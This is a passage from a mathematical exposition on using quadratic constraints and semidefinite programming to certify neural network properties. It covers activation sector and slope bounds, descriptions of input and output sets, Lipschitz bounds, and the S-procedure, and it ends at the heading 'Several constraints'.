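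The allowed region consists of two wedges that meet at the origin. At $x = 0$ the expression reduces to $-y^2$, which forces $y = 0$, so a function that does not pass through the origin lies in no sector. For example, the sigmoid $1/(1+e^{-x})$ lies in no sector because it equals $1/2$ at $x = 0$.

An offset sector moves the meeting point of the two lines to some point $(x_\star, y_\star)$ of the graph. Writing $c_\alpha = y_\star - \alpha x_\star$ and $c_\beta = y_\star - \beta x_\star$ for the intercepts of the lines, we get

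$$(y-\alpha x-c_\alpha)(\beta x+c_\beta-y) \ge 0, \qquad Q = \begin{bmatrix} -\alpha\beta & \frac{\alpha+\beta}{2} & -\frac{\alpha c_\beta+\beta c_\alpha}{2}\\ \frac{\alpha+\beta}{2} & -1 & \frac{c_\alpha+c_\beta}{2}\\ -\frac{\alpha c_\beta+\beta c_\alpha}{2} & \frac{c_\alpha+c_\beta}{2} & -c_\alpha c_\beta\end{bmatrix}.$$

For the sigmoid, the lines through $(0,1/2)$ with slopes 0 and $1/4$ give the constraint $(y-\tfrac12)(\tfrac14 x+\tfrac12-y) \ge 0$.

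Offset sectors also matter for functions that pass through the origin. Yin and colleagues study feedback loops whose equilibrium need not be at zero, and they centre each neuron's sector at its pre-activation at the equilibrium. The Lyapunov function does not change at the equilibrium, so if a constraint expression were strictly positive there, any positive multiplier would make the weighted sum positive and the proof would fail. Only constraints whose expressions equal zero at the equilibrium can help, and an offset sector's expression equals zero at its centre.

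### Slope restriction

A function is slope-restricted to $[\alpha,\beta]$ if every chord of its graph has a slope between $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Take two inputs $x$ and $x'$ with outputs $y$ and $y'$, and let $\Delta x = x - x'$ and $\Delta y = y - y'$. The condition becomes the incremental quadratic constraint

$$(\Delta y-\alpha\Delta x)(\beta\Delta x-\Delta y) = \begin{bmatrix}\Delta x\\ \Delta y\end{bmatrix}^{\!\top}\begin{bmatrix} -\alpha\beta & \frac{\alpha+\beta}{2}\\ \frac{\alpha+\beta}{2} & -1\end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix}\Delta x\\ \Delta y\end{bmatrix} \ge 0 .$$

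By the mean value theorem, the slope of each chord of a differentiable function equals the derivative at some point between the chord's endpoints. Hashemi, Ruths and Fazlyab (2020), in *Certifying Incremental Quadratic Constraints for Neural Networks via Convex Optimization*, therefore take $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to be the lowest and highest values of the derivative on the relevant range of inputs. The ReLU has no derivative at zero, but its chords have slope 0 to the left of zero, slope 1 to the right, and a slope between 0 and 1 when they cross zero.

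Fixing $x' = x_\star$ turns the slope restriction into an offset sector, so a slope-restricted function satisfies an offset sector around every point of its graph. A sector bound around a single point does not imply a slope restriction. For example, $x\sin^2 x$ always lies between 0 and $x$, but its slope is unbounded.

The slope restriction relates two input-output pairs, but a single pass through a network gives each neuron only one. The second pair can be a known point on the activation function's graph, or it can come from another neuron with the same activation function, which leads to the pairwise coupling described in a later section. It can also come from the same neuron when the network is run on a different input. The biases then cancel from all the differences, and the constraints bound how far apart the two outputs can be.

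The incremental constraint is tighter for some activation functions than for others. It is exact for the ReLU, because any $\Delta y$ between 0 and $\Delta x$ occurs for some pair of inputs on opposite sides of zero. For $\tanh$, inputs that differ by $\Delta x = 4$ have outputs that differ by at most $2\tanh 2 \approx 1.93$, but the slope restriction to $[0,1]$ allows a difference of 4.

### Bounded values and a table of constants

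If $m \le \phi(x) \le M$ for every $x$, then

$$(y-m)(M-y) \ge 0, \qquad Q = \begin{bmatrix} 0&0&0\\ 0&-1&\frac{m+M}{2}\\ 0&\frac{m+M}{2}&-mM\end{bmatrix}.$$

The inequality is $1-y^2 \ge 0$ for $\tanh$ and $y(1-y) \ge 0$ for the sigmoid. The linear inequalities $y \ge m$ and $y \le M$ describe the same range but contribute no $y^2$ term. That term can be decisive, because a negative semidefinite matrix with a zero on its diagonal must have zeros throughout that row and column.

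The table lists the constants for five common activations. The leaky ReLU has slope $a$ for negative inputs, and the exponential linear unit (ELU) approaches $-a$ as its input goes to $-\infty$.

| Activation | Slope restriction | Sector and its centre | Values |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU: $\max(0,x)$ | $[0,1]$ | $[0,1]$ at $(0,0)$ | $y \ge 0$ |
| Leaky ReLU: $x$ if $x\ge0$, else $ax$, with $a>0$ | $[\min(a,1),\max(a,1)]$ | the same, at $(0,0)$ | unbounded |
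| Sigmoid: $1/(1+e^{-x})$ | $[0,1/4]$ | $[0,1/4]$ at $(0,1/2)$ | $0<y<1$ |
| $\tanh$ | $[0,1]$ | $[0,1]$ at $(0,0)$ | $-1<y<1$ |
| ELU: $x$ if $x\ge0$, else $a(e^x-1)$, with $a>0$ | $[0,\max(a,1)]$ | the same, at $(0,0)$ | $y>-a$ |

Two entries differ from the list that Fazlyab and colleagues give. They restrict the slope of the sigmoid to $[0,1]$, which is correct but four times wider than necessary. They also give $[0,1]$ for the ELU with any positive $a$, which is wrong for $a > 1$ because the slope just left of zero is close to $a$. With $a = 2$, an input of $-0.1$ produces about $-0.19$, which lies outside the sector $[0,1]$, so a certificate that relies on that sector could be false.

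### An exact description of the ReLU

Because the ReLU runs along the boundary of its sector, the equation $y(y-x)=0$, together with $y\ge0$ and $y\ge x$, describes it without any false points. Khalife, Farhood and Garoche (2026), in *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks*, put the sector inequality in place of the equation:

$$y \ge 0, \qquad y \ge x, \qquad y(x-y) \ge 0 .$$

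The sector inequality $y(x-y)\ge0$ alone allows every $y$ between 0 and $x$, for instance all of $[0,1]$ at $x=1$ and all of $[-1,0]$ at $x=-1$. Adding $y\ge0$ forces $y=0$ for negative $x$ but still allows all of $[0,x]$ for positive $x$. Adding $y\ge x$ instead forces $y=x$ for positive $x$ but still allows all of $[x,0]$ for negative $x$. The two linear inequalities without the sector inequality allow every point on or above the ReLU graph. When all three hold, $y$ and $y-x$ are both nonnegative, so $y(x-y)\le0$, and combining this with the sector inequality gives $y(x-y)=0$.

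Either version describes the same set, but the equation lets a solver prove more, because its multiplier may be negative. Take the true claim $y(x-y) \le 0$. With the three inequalities and nonnegative weights $\lambda,\nu,\eta$, the sum to check is

$$(1+\lambda)(xy-y^2)+\nu y+\eta(y-x),$$

and for any choice of weights it becomes positive once $y$ exceeds $\eta/(1+\lambda)$ and $x$ is large enough. No certificate exists. With the equation, a multiplier of $-1$ cancels the claim and proves it at once.

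Stability proofs often use forms in $x$ and $y$ only, without the final 1, and these cannot describe the ReLU exactly. Such a form takes the same value at $(x,y)$ and $(-x,-y)$. As Vahedi Noori, Hu and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Complete Set of Quadratic Constraints for Repeated ReLU and Generalizations*, every constraint of this kind that holds for the ReLU also holds for the flipped ReLU, $-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x) = \min(0,x)$. They characterize all the valid forms, and for one neuron the answer is short. The expression $m_{11}x^2+2m_{12}xy+m_{22}y^2$ is nonnegative on the graph exactly when

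$$m_{11} \ge 0 \quad\text{and}\quad m_{11}+2m_{12}+m_{22} \ge 0,$$

where the first condition covers the branch $y=0$ and the second the branch $y=x$. Even together, these forms only force $y$ to be 0 or $x$, so the functions $y=0$ and $y=x$ satisfy them as well. Forms that mix several neurons exclude those two functions, and what remains is the ReLU and the flipped ReLU.

### Narrowing the description of tanh

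At every input except zero, the sector for $\tanh$ contains points that are not on the graph. At $x=1$ it allows any $y$ in $[0,1]$, although the true value is 0.762, and at $x=10$ it allows any $y$ in $[0,10]$. Adding the bound $1-y^2\ge0$ reduces the second range to $[0,1]$ but leaves the first unchanged. No narrower sector at the origin is valid for all inputs, because $\tanh(x)/x$ approaches 1 as $x$ approaches zero and approaches 0 as $|x|$ grows.

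Sectors centred at other points do help. Fazlyab and colleagues suggest intersecting several of them and illustrate the idea with three. To see the effect in numbers, take centres at $-2$, 0 and 2. We have $\tanh 2 \approx 0.964$, and every chord from $(2, 0.964)$ to another point of the graph has a slope between 0 and 0.582. By symmetry the same slopes work at $(-2,-0.964)$. At $x=1$ the three sectors then allow the following values:

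- centre 0: from 0 to 1;
- centre 2: from $0.964-0.582 = 0.382$ to 0.964;
- centre $-2$: from $-0.964$ to $-0.964+3\cdot0.582 = 0.782$.

Only the values from 0.382 to 0.782 lie in all three, so the interval shrinks from length 1 to 0.4. At $x=3$ the sectors allow values from 0.964 to about 1.55, and the bound on the values lowers the upper end to 1. The description is exact at the three centres. Each additional sector adds one multiplier per neuron but does not enlarge the matrix in the LMI.

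Coarse constraints on $\tanh$ can make the computed output ranges of whole networks much wider. Khalife and colleagues computed output ranges for randomly generated networks of 27 shapes, once with the sector $[0,1]$ and the bound $1-y^2\ge0$, and once with quadratic constraints fitted to the curve. The first set of constraints gave ranges between 38.7% and 94.8% wider on average, depending on the shape.

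### Activations that are not slope-restricted

Some activation functions act on several coordinates at once. MaxMin takes a pair of numbers and returns the larger followed by the smaller. GroupSort sorts the numbers within each group of a fixed size. The Householder activation, for a chosen unit vector $v$, returns $x$ if $v^\top x > 0$ and its reflection $(I-2vv^\top)x$ otherwise. Engineers use these functions in networks with small Lipschitz constants because they rearrange or reflect the input without shrinking the gradient.

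For a vector function, the slope restriction to $[0,1]$ is $\Delta y^\top(\Delta x-\Delta y)\ge0$. Softmax, which turns a vector of scores into probabilities, satisfies this even though each output depends on every input. MaxMin violates it when the input moves from $(0,0)$ to $(0,1)$, because the output then moves from $(0,0)$ to $(1,0)$ and the left side equals $-1$.

One way around the problem is to rewrite MaxMin with ReLUs:

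$$\max(x_1,x_2) = x_2+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2), \qquad \min(x_1,x_2) = x_2-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-x_1).$$

Pauli, Havens and colleagues (2024), in *Novel Quadratic Constraints for Extending LipSDP beyond Slope-Restricted Activations*, show that slope restrictions on the two ReLUs give a Lipschitz bound of only $\sqrt2$ for MaxMin, whose Lipschitz constant is 1. (LipSDP is a semidefinite program that bounds a network's Lipschitz constant.) The bound is loose because the constraints let each ReLU respond independently. When the input changes by $(1,0)$, they allow an output change of $(1,1)$, whose length is $\sqrt2$. MaxMin cannot produce this change, because its outputs are the larger and the smaller input, which always add up to $x_1+x_2$, so their sum can rise only by 1.

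Pauli and colleagues use this preserved sum. For one group of a GroupSort layer, let $s$ be the sum of the entries of $\Delta x$ and $t$ the sum of the entries of $\Delta y$. Their constraint is equivalent to

$$\lambda\left(\|\Delta x\|^2-\|\Delta y\|^2\right)+\gamma(s^2-t^2)+2\tau s(t-s)+2\nu t(s-t) \ge 0 .$$

The first term is nonnegative because sorting never increases the distance between two vectors. The others vanish because $s=t$, so $\gamma$, $\tau$ and $\nu$ may have either sign, while $\lambda$ must be nonnegative. The same argument applies to the Householder activation, except that the preserved quantity is the part of $x$ perpendicular to $v$.

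They tested the constraints on MaxMin networks trained to recognize handwritten digits. For networks with 64 units per layer, the table gives upper bounds on the Lipschitz constant and a lower bound, which is the largest gradient found at 200,000 random inputs.

| Depth | Sampled lower bound | New constraints | ReLU rewriting | Product of layer norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers | 63.35 | 73.77 | 74.31 | 83.98 |
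| 5 layers | 232.21 | 386.81 | 623.4 | 520.73 |
| 8 layers | 257.63 | 722.34 | 1683.7 | 1241 |
| 18 layers | 523.85 | 22842 | not reported | 84384 |

In the deeper networks, the ReLU rewriting gave looser bounds than multiplying the norms of the weight matrices. The new constraints gave the best upper bound in every row, though at 18 layers that bound is more than 40 times the sampled value. But when Pauli and colleagues measured input changes by the largest change in any single coordinate, the ReLU rewriting gave slightly tighter bounds on two of the two-layer networks. In their tests, setting $\tau=\nu=0$ did not change the Lipschitz bounds in the table, which suggests that the extra equations add little for this purpose.

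### Constraints for a whole network

The same kind of inequality can describe an entire network $f$. For a given matrix $Q_f$, Hashemi and colleagues want to prove

$$\begin{bmatrix} x-x'\\ f(x)-f(x')\end{bmatrix}^{\!\top} Q_f \begin{bmatrix} x-x'\\ f(x)-f(x')\end{bmatrix} \ge 0 \quad\text{for all } x, x' \text{ in a region } \mathcal{C}.$$

If $Q_f$ has diagonal blocks $L^2I$ and $-I$ and zeros elsewhere, the inequality bounds the Lipschitz constant on $\mathcal{C}$ by $L$. If the diagonal blocks are instead $-m^2I$ and $I$, the inequality requires outputs to be at least $m$ times as far apart as their inputs, so no two inputs in $\mathcal{C}$ share an output. The condition that a quadratic Lyapunov function decreases in a feedback loop also has this form, with $x'$ fixed at the equilibrium.

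The proof works layer by layer. Hashemi and colleagues first bound the pre-activations that can occur for inputs in $\mathcal{C}$, then find each neuron's range of slopes on its interval. Let $d^k$ be the difference between the layer values $x^k$ in two runs of the network, so that $d^0 = x-x'$ and $W^\ell d^\ell = f(x)-f(x')$. Let $q_k(u,v)$ be a weighted sum of the slope constraints of the layer that produces $x^{k+1}$, with $u$ and $v$ as the differences in its pre-activations and outputs, and let $q_f$ be the quadratic form of $Q_f$. The certificate is a choice of nonnegative weights for which

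$$\sum_{k=0}^{\ell-1} q_k\big(W^k d^k,\, d^{k+1}\big) \;\le\; q_f\big(d^0,\, W^\ell d^\ell\big) \quad\text{for all vectors } d^0,\dots,d^\ell .$$

This is an LMI because both sides are quadratic in the stacked differences and the weights enter linearly. When the differences come from two actual runs with inputs in $\mathcal{C}$, every term on the left is nonnegative, so the right-hand side is too.

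Restricting the region can make the Lipschitz bound much smaller. For one digit image and a ReLU network with three hidden layers, Hashemi and colleagues obtained a local bound of 6.75 near the image, compared with a global bound of 14.38 over all inputs. The local bound guarantees that the classification survives changes of up to 0.059 per pixel, up from 0.028 with the global bound. In their experiments with random $\tanh$ networks, the local bound approached the global one as the region grew.

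Fazlyab and colleagues describe a counterpart for a single input, in which $Q_f$ multiplies the vector $(x, f(x), 1)$ and the constraint holds for all $x$. Either kind of constraint can replace the network in a larger analysis, but it may also admit points that the network cannot produce. *Controller Design for Bilinear Neural Feedback Loops* (2025) uses local incremental constraints on the activations to express controller design as LMIs, and acknowledges that these constraints make the design more conservative.

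For a layer of ReLUs, Vahedi Noori and colleagues characterized every valid quadratic form without a constant term. A polynomial-time test is unlikely to do the same for whole networks. A safety claim such as $c^\top f(x) \le d$ on an input set is a quadratic constraint whose quadratic part is zero, and Froese and colleagues proved that deciding such claims is coNP-hard even with one hidden layer. Unless P = NP, any polynomial-time test that never accepts a false constraint must reject some constraints that the network satisfies.

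## Describing input sets and output sets by quadratic inequalities

A ReLU network can usually produce arbitrarily large outputs from arbitrarily large inputs, so no proof of a bound on its output can succeed without facts about the input set $\mathcal{X}$. To enter the weighted sum, these facts need the same form as the constraints on the activations:

$$\xi^\top P\,\xi \ge 0 \quad\text{whenever } x \text{ lies in } \mathcal{X}, \qquad \xi = (x, 1).$$

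A single such inequality usually also holds at some points outside $\mathcal{X}$, so we describe $\mathcal{X}$ with a family of matrices $P$. The description is exact if no point outside $\mathcal{X}$ satisfies every inequality in the family.

### Boxes

A box limits each coordinate separately, $\underline{x}_i \le x_i \le \bar{x}_i$. The product $(x_i-\underline{x}_i)(\bar{x}_i-x_i)$ is nonnegative exactly when $x_i$ lies within its limits, because outside them one factor is negative and the other positive. Give the product for coordinate $i$ a multiplier $\gamma_i \ge 0$ and let $\Gamma$ be the diagonal matrix of these multipliers. The weighted sum is

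$$\sum_i \gamma_i (x_i-\underline{x}_i)(\bar{x}_i-x_i) = \begin{bmatrix} x\\ 1\end{bmatrix}^{\!\top} \begin{bmatrix} -\Gamma & \tfrac12\Gamma(\underline{x}+\bar{x})\\ \tfrac12(\underline{x}+\bar{x})^\top\Gamma & -\underline{x}^\top\Gamma\bar{x}\end{bmatrix} \begin{bmatrix} x\\ 1\end{bmatrix} \ge 0 .$$

The description is exact, since setting all multipliers but one to zero recovers the limits on that coordinate.

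The linear inequalities $x_i \ge \underline{x}_i$ and $x_i \le \bar{x}_i$ define the same box but, like linear bounds on an activation's values, contribute no squared term. For a ReLU network, the term $-\gamma_i x_i^2$ is essential because neither the constraints for the sector $[0,1]$ nor a bound on the output contains $x_i^2$. Without it, the diagonal entry for $x_i$ would be zero, which would rule out every term that links $x_i$ to the network.

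Adding the linear inequalities to the products gains nothing, because

$$x_i-\underline{x}_i = \frac{(x_i-\underline{x}_i)(\bar{x}_i-x_i) + (x_i-\underline{x}_i)^2}{\bar{x}_i-\underline{x}_i}.$$

If a certificate uses the left side, we can replace the left side with the first term on the right. This removes a square from the sum, which cannot increase the sum, so it stays at or below zero.

### Why the multipliers stay free

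For fixed positive multipliers, the box inequality describes an ellipsoid. Its surface passes through every corner of the box, because all the products are zero there. Different multipliers give different ellipsoids, and the best one depends on the property being certified.

To see this in numbers, take the box $[-1,1]^2$ and a trivial network that returns its input, and look for an upper bound on $c^\top x$. The largest value of $c^\top x$ on the ellipsoid is

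$$\sqrt{(\gamma_1+\gamma_2)\left(\frac{c_1^2}{\gamma_1}+\frac{c_2^2}{\gamma_2}\right)} .$$

For $c = (3,1)$ the true maximum on the box is 4. Equal multipliers give a circle and the bound $\sqrt{20} \approx 4.47$, while $\gamma = (3,1)$ gives exactly 4. But for $c = (1,3)$, where the true maximum is again 4, the multipliers $(3,1)$ give 6.11, which is worse than the circle's bound. In general, multipliers proportional to $|c_i|$ make the bound exact.

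In a real network, the right weights depend on how strongly each input affects the quantity in question, and the user does not know this beforehand. Fazlyab and colleagues therefore make $P$ a variable of the semidefinite program, along with the activation multipliers. The solver then finds an over-approximation of the input set suited to the property being verified.

### Ellipsoids and polytopes

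If the input set is itself an ellipsoid with centre $x_c$ and positive definite shape matrix $\Sigma$, a single inequality describes it exactly, with one multiplier $\tau \ge 0$:

$$\tau\left(1-(x-x_c)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(x-x_c)\right) \ge 0, \qquad P = \tau\begin{bmatrix} -\Sigma^{-1} & \Sigma^{-1}x_c\\ x_c^\top\Sigma^{-1} & 1-x_c^\top\Sigma^{-1}x_c\end{bmatrix}.$$

Polytopes need more multipliers. Let $m$ inequalities $H_i x \le h_i$ define the set, where $H_i$ is the $i$-th row of a matrix $H$, and call $s_i = h_i - H_i x$ the slack of the $i$-th inequality. Inside the polytope all slacks are nonnegative, so the product of any two is nonnegative too. Weighting the products with a symmetric matrix $\Gamma$ that has nonnegative entries and a zero diagonal gives

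$$\sum_{i\ne j}\Gamma_{ij}\,s_i s_j \ge 0, \qquad P = N^\top\Gamma N \quad\text{with}\quad N = \begin{bmatrix} -H & h\end{bmatrix}.$$

The diagonal is zero because $s_i^2 \ge 0$ holds everywhere and carries no information about the set.

A false point can satisfy all the products only if every slack is zero or negative there, since one negative slack forces the sign of all the others. If the polytope is bounded, this cannot happen. Its facet normals then balance: there are positive weights $a_i$ with $\sum_i a_i H_i = 0$, so the weighted sum of slacks $\sum_i a_i s_i$ has the same value at every $x$. That value is positive if the polytope contains more than one point, and the slacks cannot all be zero or negative. (For a single point the description is exact as well.)

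For an unbounded polytope, the products of pairs of inequalities can admit points outside the set. The quadrant $x_1 \le 0$, $x_2 \le 0$ gives only the constraint $x_1x_2 \ge 0$, which also admits the opposite quadrant. A single half-space has no pairs and so gets no constraint. Adding the trivial inequality $0 \le 1$ to the list fixes both cases, because its products with the other inequalities are those linear inequalities themselves. Fazlyab and colleagues' condition for exactness is that no point satisfies $Hx > h$ in every row, which is slightly too weak for degenerate sets. The half-line $x_1 = 0$, $x_2 \le 0$ meets the condition, but the products admit the whole line $x_1 = 0$.

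*A Unified View of SDP-based Neural Network Verification through Completely Positive Programming* (Brown, Schmerling and colleagues, 2022) points out that this description omits the linear inequalities $Hx \le h$. Omitting them does not weaken the description of a bounded polytope with more than one point, because multiplying the constant sum of slacks by $s_i$ expresses $s_i$ through products and a square, as for the box. Brown and colleagues also removed one group of constraints at a time from their own stronger relaxation and measured the effect on 100 random ReLU networks with two inputs and ten hidden neurons. Removing the linear input inequalities increased the error least, and some bounds stayed exact.

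A polytope with $m$ facets gives up to $m(m-1)/2$ products of pairs of facet inequalities. To reduce this number, Fazlyab and colleagues suggest keeping only pairs of facets whose hyperplanes meet at a point of the polytope, which a linear program can check. Taken literally, this rule would discard the products for opposite faces of a box, which supply the $-x_i^2$ terms, so parallel facets need an exception.

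### The remaining products for a box

A box in $n$ dimensions is also a polytope with $2n$ facets, so its facet inequalities have $2n^2-n$ pairwise products. The description above uses $n$ of them. For a digit image with 784 pixels, that is 784 of 1,228,528 products. Fazlyab and colleagues report that adding the remaining products did not tighten their bounds.

This is an empirical remark about the instances they solved, and their experiments used ReLU networks with at most ten inputs. The extra products are not redundant in general. On the unit square, the claim $-x_1x_2 \le 0$ is true, and the product $x_1x_2 \ge 0$ proves it at once. With only the two coordinate products, the sum to check is

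$$-x_1x_2+\gamma_1x_1(1-x_1)+\gamma_2x_2(1-x_2).$$

At $(\tfrac12,0)$ it equals $\gamma_1/4$, so $\gamma_1$ must be zero, and $\gamma_2$ must be zero by symmetry. The remaining expression is positive at $(1,-1)$, so no certificate exists. A linear bound on a network's output may never need such a product, but no theorem establishes this. Brown and colleagues prove that products of different inequalities are redundant in their stronger relaxation, but that result relies on constraints that the program of Fazlyab and colleagues lacks.

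### Zonotopes

A zonotope is the image of a cube under an affine map, $x = x_c + G\theta$ with $\theta \in [0,1]^m$. The columns of $G$ are its generators. Fazlyab and colleagues accept a matrix $P$ for this set if there are multipliers $\gamma_i \ge 0$ with

$$\begin{bmatrix} x_c+G\theta\\ 1\end{bmatrix}^{\!\top} P \begin{bmatrix} x_c+G\theta\\ 1\end{bmatrix} \ge \sum_{i=1}^m\gamma_i\,\theta_i(1-\theta_i) \quad\text{for all } \theta \in \mathbb{R}^m .$$

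The right side is nonnegative on the cube, so the left side is too. The condition is a second LMI in $P$ and the multipliers. The description is exact because every half-space that contains the zonotope satisfies the condition.

Treating $\theta$ as the input is simpler. The first pre-activation $W^0x+b^0$ becomes $W^0G\theta + (W^0x_c+b^0)$, which is a first layer with new weights and biases, and the input set becomes a box. *Automated Reachability Analysis of Neural Network-Controlled Systems via Adaptive Polytopes* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2022) recommends this substitution for a verifier that accepts only boxes. The substitution can require far fewer multipliers than a description by facets. Ten generators in general position in six dimensions produce a zonotope with 504 facets and 126,756 pairs of facets, but the substitution needs only ten multipliers.

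| Input set | Multipliers | Exact? |
|---|---|---|
| Box in $n$ dimensions | $n$ | yes |
| Ellipsoid | 1 | yes |
| Polytope with $m$ facets | up to $m(m-1)/2$ | yes if bounded, otherwise not always |
| Zonotope with $m$ generators, by substitution | $m$ | yes |

### Half-spaces and polytopes for the output

If the safe set is the half-space $c^\top y \le d$, with $y = f(x)$, the property to prove is

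$$2(c^\top y-d) = \begin{bmatrix} x\\ y\\ 1\end{bmatrix}^{\!\top}\begin{bmatrix} 0&0&0\\ 0&0&c\\ 0&c^\top&-2d\end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix} x\\ y\\ 1\end{bmatrix} \le 0 .$$

With nonzero entries in the empty rows and columns, we can express properties that compare the output with the input, such as $y^2 \le \gamma x^2$. The safe set can also be nonconvex. For example, to prove that the output stays out of a ball of radius $r$ around $y_0$, we can take $r^2-\|y-y_0\|^2 \le 0$ as the property.

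Since $d$ enters the matrix linearly, it can be a decision variable. Minimizing $d$ gives the smallest upper bound on $c^\top f(x)$ that the method can certify. To enclose the outputs in a polytope, the user fixes directions $c_1,\dots,c_m$ and solves one such program for each. Each program has its own multipliers, so each facet gets its own over-approximation of the input set. Each resulting half-space contains $f(\mathcal{X})$, so their intersection does too.

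When the safe set is a polytope, its facets provide the directions. A classifier of ten digits therefore needs nine programs, one for each competing class. The choice of directions is less obvious when the aim is to enclose the outputs as tightly as possible. Hu, Fazlyab and colleagues (2020) note in *Reach-SDP* that finding a minimum-volume polytope directly is difficult, and they also fix the directions beforehand.

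### The smallest ellipsoid around the outputs

A single program can optimize the orientation of an ellipsoid. The ellipsoid is the set of $y$ satisfying $\|Ry+r\|^2 \le 1$, where the positive definite matrix $R$ and the vector $r$ are unknown. Its centre is $-R^{-1}r$ and its volume is proportional to $1/\det R$, so the program minimizes the convex function $-\log\det R$ to make the volume as small as possible. However, expanding the ellipsoid's inequality gives terms in $R^2$ and $Rr$, which make the matrix inequality nonlinear in the unknowns.

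Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas (2019), in *Probabilistic Verification and Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks via Semidefinite Programming*, remove the nonlinearity with a Schur complement, a standard way to trade a square for a larger matrix. For a network with one hidden layer, let $z = (x, x^1, 1)$. Then $Ry+r = RW^1x^1 + Rb^1 + r$, which equals $F^\top z$ for a matrix $F$ that depends affinely on $R$ and $r$. Let $K$ collect everything else in the sum: the facts about the input and the activations, and the constant $-1$ from the property. The certificate requires $K+FF^\top \preceq 0$, and this is equivalent to

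$$\begin{bmatrix} K & F\\ F^\top & -I\end{bmatrix} \preceq 0 .$$

The equivalence follows from the quadratic form of the larger matrix at $(z,w)$, which is $z^\top Kz + 2w^\top F^\top z - \|w\|^2$. For fixed $z$, this is largest at $w = F^\top z$, where it equals $z^\top(K+FF^\top)z$. The larger matrix is affine in all the unknowns, so the condition is an LMI, with one additional row for each output.

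### Facets or ellipsoids

In two dimensions, a polytope with a few facets fits well. Hu and colleagues enclose the states of a two-dimensional system with eight facets, whose normals are all the nonzero vectors with entries $-1$, 0 and 1. They observe that well-chosen facets can give very tight sets, but that finding good ones in higher dimensions can be prohibitively hard. Choosing normals the same way in six dimensions would give 728 directions, each with its own program to solve. They use ellipsoids for a six-dimensional quadrotor.

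An ellipsoid can be a loose bound when the true set has a different shape. If the true set is a cube, the smallest ellipsoid around it has 1.57 times its area in two dimensions and 17.4 times its volume in six. Boxes are simple to describe, with only $2n$ facets in $n$ dimensions, but they fit round sets almost as badly. The smallest box around a ball has 1.27 times the ball's area in two dimensions and 12.4 times its volume in six.

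Entesari and Fazlyab still use facets but compute their directions from the weights. If $Cx \le d$ and $y = Wx+b$ with $W$ invertible, then $CW^{-1}y \le d+CW^{-1}b$, so the rows of $CW^{-1}$ are the facet normals after the layer. For other weight matrices they use a pseudo-inverse, and after each ReLU layer they add the directions for $y_i \ge 0$. They then discard near-duplicate directions. In a quadrotor example over 12 time steps, this required solving 426 optimization problems, took 214 seconds, and gave tight sets. A method with 12 fixed directions per step took 19 seconds. Neither method uses semidefinite programs to compute its bounds, so these times are weak evidence of how much computation quadratic constraints need. The directions would work with any verifier that can bound $c^\top y$, though.

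### Random inputs

A Gaussian input can take any value, so no bounded set contains all of its possible values. In their paper on probabilistic verification, Fazlyab and colleagues use a confidence region instead, a set $\mathcal{E}_p$ that contains the random input $X$ with probability at least $p$. If the mean is $x_c$ and the covariance matrix is $\Sigma$, they take the ellipsoid

$$\mathcal{E}_p = \{x : (x-x_c)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(x-x_c) \le t\}.$$

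For a Gaussian in $n$ dimensions, $t$ is the $p$-quantile of the chi-squared distribution with $n$ degrees of freedom, the value that the sum of the squares of $n$ independent standard Gaussians stays below with probability $p$. For any other distribution with the same mean and covariance, $t = n/(1-p)$ is large enough, by Chebyshev's inequality. This general value is larger than the Gaussian one, for example 40 instead of 5.99 when $n = 2$ and $p = 0.95$.

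If a certificate shows that $f(\mathcal{E}_p) \subseteq \mathcal{S}$, then $f(X)$ lies in $\mathcal{S}$ whenever $X$ lies in $\mathcal{E}_p$, so the output is safe with probability at least $p$. By the same argument, any ellipsoid containing $f(\mathcal{E}_p)$ is a confidence region for the output. Fazlyab and colleagues compute such ellipsoids at the 95% level for random networks with two inputs, two outputs and one hidden layer of 10, 30 or 50 neurons. One can bisect on $p$ to find the largest probability that can be certified for a given safe set, since a certificate for one ellipsoid also covers every smaller one with the same centre and shape.

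The bound on the probability can be very loose even when the certificate itself is tight. Suppose the network returns its input, and the 95% ellipsoid lies in the safe half-space and touches its boundary. A Gaussian input then violates the property with probability 0.7% in two dimensions and about 0.001% in ten, but the method guarantees only that this probability is at most 5%. The gap arises because the 5% covers inputs outside the ellipsoid in every direction, but only those beyond the half-space's boundary are unsafe.

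## How the S-procedure combines constraints and what it loses

The S-procedure is the rule that justifies the weighted sum in a certificate. Let $z$ be the vector of all layer values and let $q_0, q_1, \dots, q_p$ be quadratic functions of $z$. To show that the facts $q_1(z) \ge 0, \dots, q_p(z) \ge 0$ imply the property $q_0(z) \le 0$, it suffices to find multipliers $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_p \ge 0$ with

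$$q_0(z) + \sum_{i=1}^p \lambda_i\, q_i(z) \le 0 \quad\text{for all } z \in \mathbb{R}^n .$$

This holds because $\sum_i\lambda_i q_i(z)$ is nonnegative at any $z$ where the facts hold, so $q_0(z) \le -\sum_i\lambda_i q_i(z) \le 0$.

If $M_i$ is the matrix of $q_i$, so that $q_i(z) = (z,1)^\top M_i\,(z,1)$, the condition is equivalent to the LMI $M_0 + \sum_i \lambda_i M_i \preceq 0$. A quadratic function that is never positive has a negative semidefinite matrix, because every vector with a nonzero last entry is a multiple of some $(z,1)$, and every other vector is a limit of such vectors.

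The search for multipliers can fail even when the facts imply the property. The S-procedure is lossless for a class of problems if this never happens. According to Pólik and Terlaky's *A Survey of the S-Lemma* (2007), Lur'e and Postnikov were probably the first to use the method in practice, and the S comes from an auxiliary matrix in early stability proofs.

### One constraint

The S-lemma, proved by Yakubovich in 1971, states that the S-procedure is lossless for a single constraint if some point $z_0$ satisfies it strictly, meaning $q_1(z_0) > 0$. It applies to the introductory example with the single constraint $y(x-y) \ge 0$, which holds strictly at $x = 1$, $y = 1/2$, so the search over $\lambda$ is guaranteed to find the smallest $\gamma$ that the sector allows.

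The strict point is necessary. Take the fact $-x^2 \ge 0$, which only $x = 0$ satisfies, and the property $x \le 0$. The property follows, but $x - \lambda x^2$ is positive for small positive $x$, whatever the value of $\lambda$. The damage is slight in this case, because every weaker bound $x \le \varepsilon$ with $\varepsilon > 0$ has a certificate:

$$x - \varepsilon - \frac{x^2}{4\varepsilon} = -\frac{(x-2\varepsilon)^2}{4\varepsilon} \le 0 .$$

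### Several constraints

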